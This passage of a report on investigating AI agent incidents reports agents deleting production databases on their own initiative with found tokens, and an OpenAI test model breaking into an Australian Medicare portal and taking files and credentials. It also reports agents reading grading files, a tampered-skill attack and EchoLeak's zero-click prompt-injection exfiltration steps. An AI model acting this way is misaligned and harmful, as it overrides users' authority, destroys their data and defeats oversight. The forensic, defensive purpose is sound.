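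Bühler and colleagues tested this on 77 tasks, using OpenAI's agent software Codex with three models and running each task three times. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more similar to each other than a set that included runs of another task. So the summaries capture something about what the agent was doing. But the researchers chose the other task because its instructions differed most from the first task's, which made the sets easier to tell apart. Investigators usually have a harder problem, such as telling a normal database update from a harmful one, and this result does not show how well AgentSpy would do that.

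They then looked for behaviour that ordinary tests miss. There were 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers inspected the reports and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of them, or 18.2%. This is not a share of runs, because one odd run out of three was enough to flag a combination. The models also differed widely:

| Model | Combinations with three passing runs | Flagged for unrelated activity |
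|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 21 | 3 |

In eight of the flagged combinations, the agent used a network service that the researchers considered irrelevant; in six, it read the files used to grade it; and in five, it explored the machine. Some combinations involved more than one of these. The two researchers almost always agreed on the labels, but some labels depend on how strictly one reads the task. For instance, they counted a web search during the citation check as irrelevant, although the agent was searching for the titles it had to verify.

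The security rules did well on a small test. In 25 runs with a tampered skill, the agent carried out the attack 18 times, and AgentSpy detected 14 of these. It raised no false alarms in the other 7 runs or in 25 runs with an untampered task. All four misses involved a script that added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, the program that tracks versions of code. The change was inside the agent's permitted folder and involved no network connection, so no rule applied. It would have caused harm only later, when the agent sent code to that address.

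AgentSpy can help reconstruct an incident only if it was already running beforehand. The researchers tested it with only one harness. When they couldn't tell from AgentSpy's report what an agent was trying to do, they opened the transcript. An investigator needs the system calls to find out what `sync_cache.sh` did, and the transcript to find out that the instruction to run it came from a tampered skill.

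### How complete, portable and verifiable the logs are

OpenClaw's transcripts are unusually detailed. Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with an earlier forensic study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building groups of agents. That study recovered no reasoning and no structured record of tool calls. AutoGen's developers had phased out the logging that might have supplied some of this information. So the completeness of a log depends heavily on which product the deployer chose.

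The 90-study review by Wang and colleagues offers some useful tests of whether a log is complete. The log needs to connect the tool calls in a run, not just list them, and show what each agent was allowed to do as well as its name. It also needs to include messages between agents, because a log of each agent's own calls can miss one agent passing a task to another.

Portability is the ability to move logs between tools and compare logs from different agents. A shared format only partly achieves this because, according to the review, two logs with the same structure may not mean the same thing. One harness might write "success" when a command returns exit code 0, while another might write it when it receives any reply. An examiner who merges the two logs without checking for this difference would treat some failures as successes.

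Verifiability is also unfinished. Wang and colleagues list more complete, portable and verifiable records among the goals for future research.

### Hash-chained logs

A hash-chained log makes later changes to a record detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a different text that produces it. Each entry in the log includes the fingerprint of the entry before. In this example the fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones:

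| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Created folder `archive`: success | None | 4c1e |
| 2 | Moved `notes.txt`: success | 4c1e | 9a07 |
| 3 | Moved `plan.txt`: success | 9a07 | d352 |

If someone later changes "success" to "failed" in entry 1, its fingerprint no longer matches the value stored in entry 2, 4c1e. Deleting entry 2 breaks the chain in the same way.

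However, a person who controls the whole file can change entry 1 and then recalculate every fingerprint after it. To make this detectable, the deployer has to send the latest fingerprint, d352, to someone who cannot alter the log and has no reason to help conceal a change, such as an outside timestamping service. Any rewritten version of these three entries will then end in a fingerprint that differs from the one sent. Someone could still remove entries added after d352 unnoticed until the deployer sends a newer fingerprint.

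The chain cannot prove that entry 1 was true when the harness wrote it. If the harness wrote "success" although Windows had not created the folder, the chain preserves the false entry as securely as a true one. It also cannot reveal an action that the harness never logged, such as the upload of the keys by `sync_cache.sh`. To check entry 1, an examiner would still have to look for the folder on the disk or in the operating system's own records.

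## Reconstructing a deletion from infrastructure records: PocketOS and a Terraform case

Gupta's agent lost files on his own computer. In two cases from early 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude models used valid credentials to delete live databases hosted by outside companies. Investigators could therefore also look for evidence in those companies' records. Both hosting companies later recovered copies that their customers could not see.

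### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It hosted its database with a company called Railway. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, not on the live system.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X on 25 April. By his account, the agent encountered a credential mismatch, presumably a password or key that did not match what the system expected. It decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a customer's data. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. The agent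 used it to send Railway a single request, which deleted the volume holding the live database.

Crane wrote that this took nine seconds, though he did not say what he was timing. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April, which fits Crane's "yesterday afternoon". The volume's backups disappeared at the same moment, and the most recent backup PocketOS could still restore was three months old. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the data.

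### The request

Crane published the request with the token removed. It contains the address of Railway's API, an operation called `volumeDelete` and the first part of the volume's identifier. On 28 April, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab published the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirmed that an agent had used a token stored on the customer's machine to call `volumeDelete` on a production volume, and that the API had accepted the request as valid. Crane was publicly attacking Railway at the time, so their agreement on this point is strong evidence.

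A log entry from Railway would be stronger still and could add the exact time and the account behind the token, but the company does not appear to have published one. The request in Abdelwahab's post matches Crane's exactly, including the place where the identifier breaks off, so he may have copied it. Simplified code in an earlier post by Abdelwahab includes a user's identifier along with the volume's, but that code is for delayed deletions, and the agent's request took a different route.

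When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard, the website for managing services, Railway waited 48 hours before deleting it, and the customer could cancel during that time. Deletions through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab acknowledged the difference, and Railway has since added the same delay to API deletions.

Another customer had lost a live database through this gap eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's forum, antjanlaban (2026) wrote that they had meant to remove one of two conflicting volumes but had called `volumeDelete` on the wrong one. The post mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that the operation was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Cooper first told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", although his support staff had recently told this customer that it was.

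### The token

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane wrote that every token is "effectively root", meaning its holder can do anything. Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds, including one that works only in a single project and can be limited to one environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

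Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens limit where the holder can act. But apart from a login system for third-party apps, Abdelwahab described no way to limit what the holder can do there, for example by allowing changes to web addresses but not the deletion of volumes. A token for staging alone would have prevented this deletion, but companies usually attach their own web addresses to the live system, and a token limited to that system could presumably still have deleted its database. Railway's record of the token's creation, together with a copy of the page Crane used, would show whether he chose the widest scope or received it by default.

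### The agent's reply

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer as a confession. Like the Replit agent's apology, the answer is weak evidence of motive, but an investigator could check parts of it. The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and the conversation would show whether that was true. It also wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and a transcript would list any pages it had opened.

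The agent's claim that it violated every principle it was given is doubtful. The one safety rule it quoted at length forbids destructive Git commands. A request to Railway's API isn't a Git command, so the agent may have violated the rule's intent but not its wording. Crane treated the reply as proof that the safeguards in Cursor's instructions and in PocketOS's own had both failed. An investigator would want to read both sets of instructions in full before agreeing.

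The agent also wrote that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. No outside record can confirm that it guessed, but the transcript could help by showing where the agent got the volume's identifier. The explanation would be plausible if the identifier came from a staging configuration file, but hard to believe if it came from a list that labelled the volume "production". Neither Crane nor Cursor appears to have published that part of the transcript.

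### Rebuilding the bookings

On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect their cars. PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup, which got the rental companies working again but lacked every reservation made since. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, which had survived because they were stored in other systems.

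Any of these sources might hold only part of a booking. Suppose a driver paid $240 on 2 April for a car to collect on 25 April. Stripe would show who paid, when and how much, but perhaps not which car they booked. The confirmation email might give the type of car and the original collection time. If the driver later rang to move the collection to the afternoon, the change might appear only in the calendar. The rental company would then have to decide which source was the most recent, or call the driver.

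The same records help measure the loss. Stripe still listed and billed PocketOS customers who had signed up in the previous three months, but the restored database had no accounts for them. A list of paying customers without accounts therefore gives a minimum for what was missing, without relying on anything the agent or Railway reported.

### What Railway recovered

A better copy of the data than the three-month-old backup had survived. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a later post in which Crane wrote that Cooper had messaged him that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, dates that post to Sunday 26 April. Crane and Cooper both told ABC that the restore took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Those 30 minutes began on Sunday, and PocketOS had been without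 the data since Friday afternoon. Early reports that three months of records were gone were accurate at the time but out of date within days.

It is unclear which copy Railway used. Crane had concluded that Railway stored backups on the same volume as the data, citing the company's documentation. In a February 2026 copy of its documentation, Railway does warn that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but the warning does not specify where the backups are stored. A reply in muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026), another forum thread, also treats wiping a volume and deleting it as separate actions with different chances of recovery.

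Abdelwahab said the agent's request had made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. He added that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any of its own. Cooper mentioned both kinds to ABC but did not say which he had restored. Crane thought the ordinary backups had been deleted with the volume, which is wrong if they survived but may be right if Railway needed the disaster copy.

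Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware described the restore as apparently complete. Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds* reports that 46 minutes of data were lost, but gives no source. PocketOS could test both claims by searching the recovered database for the last bookings that Stripe recorded before the deletion. It would also have to merge in whatever the rental companies had entered since Saturday.

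Before this recovery, Railway had called antjanlaban's database permanently deleted after the same operation. Railway may have had a disaster backup then too and not offered it, or the two databases may have differed in a way that neither thread explains. Either way, a provider's first answer about what it can recover is not conclusive.

### How the retellings diverge

Some later accounts changed details that an investigator would rely on. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found an AWS key, which would give access to Amazon's cloud. Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a Railway token, so an investigator who followed Smith would request logs from the wrong company. ABC described Cursor as Railway's own code editor, which would make Railway responsible for the agent as well as the database.

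Other accounts place the agent closer to the live system than Crane does. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS was using the agent against live infrastructure, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation refers to a decision to give it access to production code. According to Crane, the agent was working on staging and got into production on its own, where it deleted a database, not code. TechSpot has a point, though, because a token left within the agent's reach did give it access to live infrastructure, even if nobody intended this.

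LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* (2026) reports that staging and production shared the deleted volume. The agent had written only that it hadn't checked whether the two environments shared it.

The credential mismatch is the best-supported explanation for why the agent acted, although it rests on Crane's account and the agent's reply. Railway confirms only that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated. Neither company supports the explanation that the agent was told to "clean up", and the agent's reply contradicts it. Such an order did contribute to the DataTalks.Club deletion two months earlier.

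### The parties' claims of fault

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. He accused Cursor of failing to deliver the protection against destructive commands that it advertised, and listed earlier complaints. In one from December 2025, an agent kept running commands after a user told it to run nothing, and a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug. He considered Railway's failures arguably worse because they affected every customer with live data there. Besides the token and the backups, he objected that Railway deleted volumes without asking for confirmation and was encouraging customers to connect agents to its platform. He had contacted lawyers and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post.

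Cooper told ABC that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the API that lacked the delay. The phrase identifies the agent as the customer's, but Cooper also said in the statement that Railway had since fixed the API. Abdelwahab was more willing to admit that the design had contributed. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

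Some of Railway's users blamed Crane. In sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one commenter wrote that others would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file. Crane had already written that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. Investigators could fairly test that claim by reviewing how staff stored other powerful tokens.

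### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another project's website to AWS. By about 11 pm the agent had deleted the courses' live database and the servers and network around it. He published a post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026).

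The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the real resources it manages. The command `terraform apply` creates anything in the description that is missing from the state file. The command `terraform destroy` removes everything the state file lists.

Claude advised Grigorev to give the new project its own Terraform setup. He added it to the course platform's setup instead, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and started creating everything again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalled seeing about a hundred planned resources when he expected five or six. He had turned off the agent's permission prompts, so it was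 already creating them when he stopped it.

He then told the agent to delete the new duplicates and leave the existing system alone. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. He did not notice that when the agent unpacked the folder, it replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then suggested `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the clean-up.

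| Moment | What the state file listed | What `terraform destroy` would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work on the new computer | Nothing | Nothing |
| After Grigorev stopped `terraform apply` | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the old folder | The live course platform | The live course platform |

The small setup mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune (2026) blamed for the loss, explains only the duplicates. `terraform destroy` could not have deleted the course platform until the old state file was swapped back in. AWS's logs could show the deletions but not the swap, which happened on Grigorev's computer. The agent's transcript would show the swap, and the state file's modification time might too.

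It is less certain what Grigorev approved. In the post-mortem he writes that the proposal looked logical and he didn't stop the agent. In the interview he remembers thinking "Let's nuke it", and Rootly's summary lists his approval among the causes. Grigorev also quotes the agent's proposal in two quite different wordings. People rarely remember chat messages exactly, so the difference doesn't make him unreliable, but an investigator would need the transcript to tell whether he gave permission or only failed to object.

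### What AWS could restore

Grigorev was not worried at first, because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 am. But his list of backups was empty. The database service's event log still had an entry for that night's backup, although nothing opened when he clicked it. The entry proved that AWS had made a backup and gave him something specific to ask about.

Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and got a reply in about 40 minutes. AWS confirmed that the database and all its snapshots were gone, but it found a snapshot on its side that he could not see and made it available 24 hours after the deletion. In the post-mortem, Grigorev says the backups were missing because the API request covered everything, while in the interview he says AWS removes the backups whenever a customer deletes this type of database. The logged request might show whether it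 explicitly included deleting the backups.

The restored table of course answers contained 1,943,200 rows, and Grigorev wrote that AWS had restored everything. His row count is firmer evidence than anything published about PocketOS's recovery, but he gives no count from before the deletion. If the snapshot was the one from 2 am on 26 February, it would lack anything students submitted during the next 21 hours. Most of the data clearly came back. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated 7 March, eight days after the restore, still describes two and a half years of data as lost.

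Unlike Crane, Grigorev accepted the blame. He wrote that the incident was his fault because he had let the agent run Terraform commands without reviewing them and had never fully tested his backups. In the interview he added that he would not have made this mistake by hand, because he knew what running `terraform destroy` with the live state file would do. His admissions are credible because they count against him, but they don't establish why the agent unpacked the folder where it did.

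His fixes address the causes he identified. He moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and made backups that Terraform does not manage. An automatic job now restores the latest backup as a new database every night and runs a query to check that it works. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

### What the provider's log can prove

A complete log entry at Railway or AWS would prove when a deletion request arrived, which resource it targeted and which token it used, but not that the data was gone, since both companies still had a copy after the deletion.

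The same API response can mean different things at different times. In August 2026, a Railway customer, meirelon, complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that `volumeDelete` returned "true" but the volume remained. Railway's support bot explained that the volume was still in the new 48-hour delay before deletion. Before Railway introduced that delay in April, it would have deleted the volume immediately. An investigator therefore needs to know how the API worked on the day of the incident.

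The log may not show that an agent was involved either. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway's API had treated the request like one from a command line or an automated build. The evidence that Cursor's agent sent the request comes from PocketOS.

The log also can't show what the agent believed it was deleting. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had meant to delete a staging volume, and Grigorev's agent was supposed to be removing duplicates. The providers' logs would identify a production volume and a live course database, but the entries would look the same whether or not the agents knew what they were deleting.

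## Telling the agent from the person whose access it used

A company's own audit log, like Railway's, may not show an agent's part in an action. If an employee lets an agent work through their account, the log shows the employee's name. If several programs share one token, it shows the service the token belongs to.

### One action, two log entries

In an invented example, Maria Ortiz, a sales manager, asks an agent to tidy her company's customer database, and the agent deletes a list of contacts. The table shows what the database's log might contain under two arrangements. In the first, the agent works inside the session Ortiz opened when she logged in. In the second, the company's identity system has issued the agent its own token, which names both the agent and Ortiz.

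| Field | Agent uses Ortiz's session | Agent has its own token |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:41:07 | 10:41:07 |
| Action | Delete list L-208 | Delete list L-208 |
| Account | m.ortiz | crm-assistant |
| Acting for | Not recorded | m.ortiz |
| Session | 88213, opened 08:55 | 90417, opened 10:38 |
| Client program | Chrome | crm-assistant 2.3 |
| Agent run | Not recorded | Run 5521, call 17 |
| Result | Success | Success |

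Engineers call the first arrangement impersonation and the second delegation. A manager who read the first entry would reasonably conclude that Ortiz had deleted the list. The second entry would let the manager read call 17 in the transcript of run 5521.

Even the second entry doesn't show that Ortiz wanted the list deleted. "Acting for" means only that the agent was using authority she had given it. The agent's name in the entry is also only as reliable as its source. An identity system that issues the token can confirm the name, but if the harness fills in the field itself, a fault in the harness can make the name wrong.

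### Separating the two afterwards

When the log contains only the first kind of entry, investigators have to work out from other evidence whether Ortiz or the agent deleted the list.

The best method is usually to match the agent's transcript to the log by time and parameters. If the transcript contains a call to delete list L-208 at 10:41:05 and the log shows that deletion two seconds later, the agent probably made it. The list number is stronger evidence than the time, because entries can match on time by chance. If Ortiz was also working in the database, with her own actions appearing in the log about once every 100 seconds, and an investigator accepts any entry within five seconds before or after a tool call, there is roughly a 10% chance that one of hers falls in that window. For three calls in a row the chance is about 1 in 1,000, but only if her timing was unrelated to the agent's.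 If she was checking the agent's work as it ran, her actions would cluster around its calls and match more often.

Matching can also fail when the agent did act. A harness may resend a request that timed out, which leaves two log entries for one call. An agent may run a script that makes 300 requests, but the transcript doesn't list them separately.

Session and client identifiers help if the agent logged in separately. A session on Ortiz's account that opened at 10:38, while her earlier one had been open since 08:55, would point to a second user, though Ortiz might have opened it herself on her phone. But an agent that controls her open browser shares her session, and the log then shows Chrome for both. The client name is also unreliable because each program supplies its own, so any program can send Chrome's name.

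Process ancestry is the chain of programs that started one another on a computer. If the harness started a command shell and the shell started the program that sent the deletion, the chain leads back to the harness. But many coding agents run inside an editor with its own terminal, and a command the employee types there can have the same ancestor as one the model requested. If an agent schedules a job for midnight, the computer's scheduler starts it, so the harness doesn't appear among the job's ancestors. The harness is also missing when the agent acts through a program that was already running, such as a browser.

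Action rate is the easiest sign to check and the weakest. Ortiz couldn't have deleted 40 lists one by one in 12 seconds, but she could have selected them all and pressed one button, or run a script. A slow rate doesn't rule out the agent either, because the model needs time to produce each call, and an agent that waits for approval can only go as fast as the person approving.

Without a transcript, an investigator may be able to show that software carried out the action, and perhaps that the agent's harness started it, but will struggle to show that the model requested it. Even when a transcript matches the action exactly, the investigator needs a separate record of the approval prompt and the employee's answer to establish whether the employee approved the call.

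### The Kiro disruption

On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour disruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed approval from a second person, which such changes normally require.

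Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The misconfiguration was in a role, a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the disruption had affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it.

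Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause, but their accounts overlap. Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", so it accepted that they were. It also told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which fits the report that Kiro had the engineer's permissions. Each explanation of the cause would need different records to support it.

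| Claim | Made by | What would test it | Published so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro chose to delete the environment | Financial Times' sources | Kiro's transcript, matched to the deletion in AWS's audit log | Neither |
| The engineers let the agent work without intervening | A senior AWS employee | Kiro's approval settings that day and any approvals given | Amazon's description of the default settings |
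| The role allowed more than it should have | Amazon | The role's permissions before and after the repair, and who had set them | Amazon's statement |
| The disruption lasted 13 hours | Financial Times' sources | Cost Explorer's monitoring records | Amazon called it "brief" |

Amazon's evidence, if released, could prove that the role was too broad, which would explain why the deletion was possible. To show that AI was not a cause, Amazon would also need some reason to think that an engineer with the same role and the same problem would have deleted the environment too, not just that one could have. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To assess this, a reader would need to know how many changes people and agents each made, and how many of each went wrong.

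The approval record might matter most. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user changes the settings. So either someone had changed them, or someone approved the deletion. Amazon's claim of "user error" would be much stronger if an engineer had read "delete and recreate" and clicked yes than if the engineer had let the agent run unattended. Grigorev's approval of `terraform destroy` was uncertain for the same reason.

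Amazon's remedies are consistent with both versions of events. The company began requiring a second person's review for access to live systems. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with simple user error, but the rule would also stop a careless engineer working without an agent.

It is also unclear how anyone established Kiro's part in the outage. If Kiro worked through the engineer's role, the audit log may show only the role. In that case, someone must have read Kiro's transcript or asked the engineer. The Financial Times mentioned an internal post-mortem that presumably includes this detail, but Amazon has not published it.

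The evidence about a second outage is thinner. Amazon employees told the newspaper that it involved another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Its denial was therefore about where the event happened, and does not rule out an AI tool's involvement. DZRH News' *Amazon's cloud was hit by two outages involving AI tools in December* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, places both outages in December, although other summaries date only the first.

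A later dispute shows why an investigator should ask for early drafts of a post-mortem. In March 2026 Fortune described an internal Amazon document that had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a separate series of incidents. CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the staff meeting about the document. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. The deletion might have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassment. The document's editing history, with the reasons given for the change, would help an investigator tell which.

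### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent had no employee's account to use, and Services Australia learned of the access only because OpenAI wrote to it.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for this and for unauthorised access to other government sites. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the statement at length. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it discovered a way into the non-public part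 of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, ran commands there and retrieved internal files.

OpenAI's descriptions of the four sites its agents used suggest that the same developer's agents could look different in each site's logs. The last column is inferred from how such systems usually work.

| Site | How the agent obtained information, according to OpenAI | Who the site's log would probably show |
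|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Made the server run commands | An unnamed visitor, then the server's own account |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Used credentials that a public map supplies to browsers | A user of the public map |
| Victorian health department | Found an exposed access key | Whoever the key belonged to |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Used other companies' browsing and download services | Those companies |

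OpenAI connected these actions with its agents using its own records. After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, it began searching earlier training and testing runs for similar behaviour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the search covered "billions" of runs and that OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) gives the date as 11 August.

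Time zones may explain that difference, and they probably also explain a more important disagreement about the date of the intrusion. Information Age puts it between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives 18 June. At that hour in Australia, it was still late morning on 18 June in San Francisco. An investigator who searched the portal's logs for 18 June in Australian time would have missed the intrusion.

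### Why the notice came on 10 September

OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on 10 September, about four weeks after documenting the case. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the email to an address where the public can report security weaknesses. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message at 2:12 pm on 11 September. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

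The agency's staff first tested for the weakness, with help from penetration testers, who try to break into systems to find flaws. They had confirmed it by 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 pm that day. The tests showed that an outsider could have got in as OpenAI described, but not that its agent had done so or what else the agent had done. To establish that, staff needed the portal's logs, which they were still checking against OpenAI's email on 18 September.

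According to the email, the model had created a small test file on the server and read it back. A file on the server with the same name, dated early on 19 June, would link OpenAI's transcript to the government's records much more firmly than a matching time alone. But the agency was already repairing and securing systems by 14 September, and repairs can overwrite such a file unless someone copies the server first.

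OpenAI's account also changed on whether the model had accessed credentials. The email said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that it had, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September said much the same. But OpenAI's statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have found more by then, or it may have recognised that the settings files mentioned in the email contained passwords or keys. If anyone had used those credentials afterwards, the logs would show a legitimate account at work. Services Australia would therefore need to know which credentials the agent had retrieved and check every later use of them.

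### The hearing and what followed

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. Kwon could not see the agency's monitoring, but the agency had apparently noticed nothing in almost three months.

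Kwon said OpenAI had waited to learn more of the facts but should have sent a partial notice sooner. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also explained the public inbox, saying staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. He said OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time and had recently warned New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours.

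The hearing also covered OpenAI's search for other cases, which went back to November 2025. The company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was using its own models to help search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Kwon said it had found no further cases involving Australian websites. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches. Both companies were describing searches of their own records. The strength of their findings as evidence depends on how many known intrusions the same search would catch, which a company could measure by planting some among the transcripts.

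The government ordered a rapid review of the incident and on 10 November accepted the review's 18 recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government did not release the findings or the report. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

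On 23 November the government also tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. They are good evidence of when officials learned of the breach and what they did next, and Information Age's timeline draws on them. But the public account of what the agent did inside the portal still comes mainly from OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the "clear indication" was that the agent had obtained nobody's personal details. Without the review's findings, outsiders can't tell whether he was relying on the portal's logs or on what OpenAI had told his government.

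## Reconstructing data leaks through Microsoft 365 Copilot

Services Australia learned from OpenAI that an agent had already got into its portal. Companies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot have usually learned only that a researcher showed, on a test account, that their data could have leaked. Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers questions by searching the emails, chats and files that the user can open, so an outsider who can influence it may be able to reach all of them.

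A report of this kind is a disclosure, and there is an incident only if the same thing happened to a real company's data. The evidence for a disclosure is usually good, because the researcher can repeat the attack and Microsoft can check it. Establishing that an incident also took place requires records that Microsoft and its customers hold and the researcher has never seen.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, Aim Security revealed a flaw in Copilot that it named EchoLeak. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) wrote that Aim's researchers had reported several versions of the attack to Microsoft. Ravia also warned that similar attacks might work on other assistants that search a company's documents.

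The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how an attacker with no account at a company can extract confidential data through its Copilot. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for the assistant. Later the employee asks Copilot about something confidential, and Copilot's search adds the email to the model's input along with the confidential material. The model follows the email's instructions and puts an image in its reply, with the confidential data in the image's web address. When the employee's program loads the image, it sends that address, including the data, outside the company. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee does not have to open the email or follow a link.

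EchoLeak worked despite three defences in Copilot: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed external links from replies, and a browser rule that blocked content from unapproved domains.

Accounts differ on what set off the attack. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot read the email while scanning the mailbox in the background. In the case study, Copilot read it because the employee had asked a question. This matters to an investigator because a question leaves an entry in the audit log under the employee's name, and a background scan might not. The case study gives the steps in more detail and is probably right. Goldman adds that Copilot hid the source of the instructions, so the employee could not have traced them from the reply.

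Aim found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, discovered related problems in May, and had finished the fix by the time Aim published on 11 June. Microsoft listed the flaw in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-32711. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft's advisory called it "AI command injection" and rated it critical.

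### Could Microsoft know that no customer was affected?

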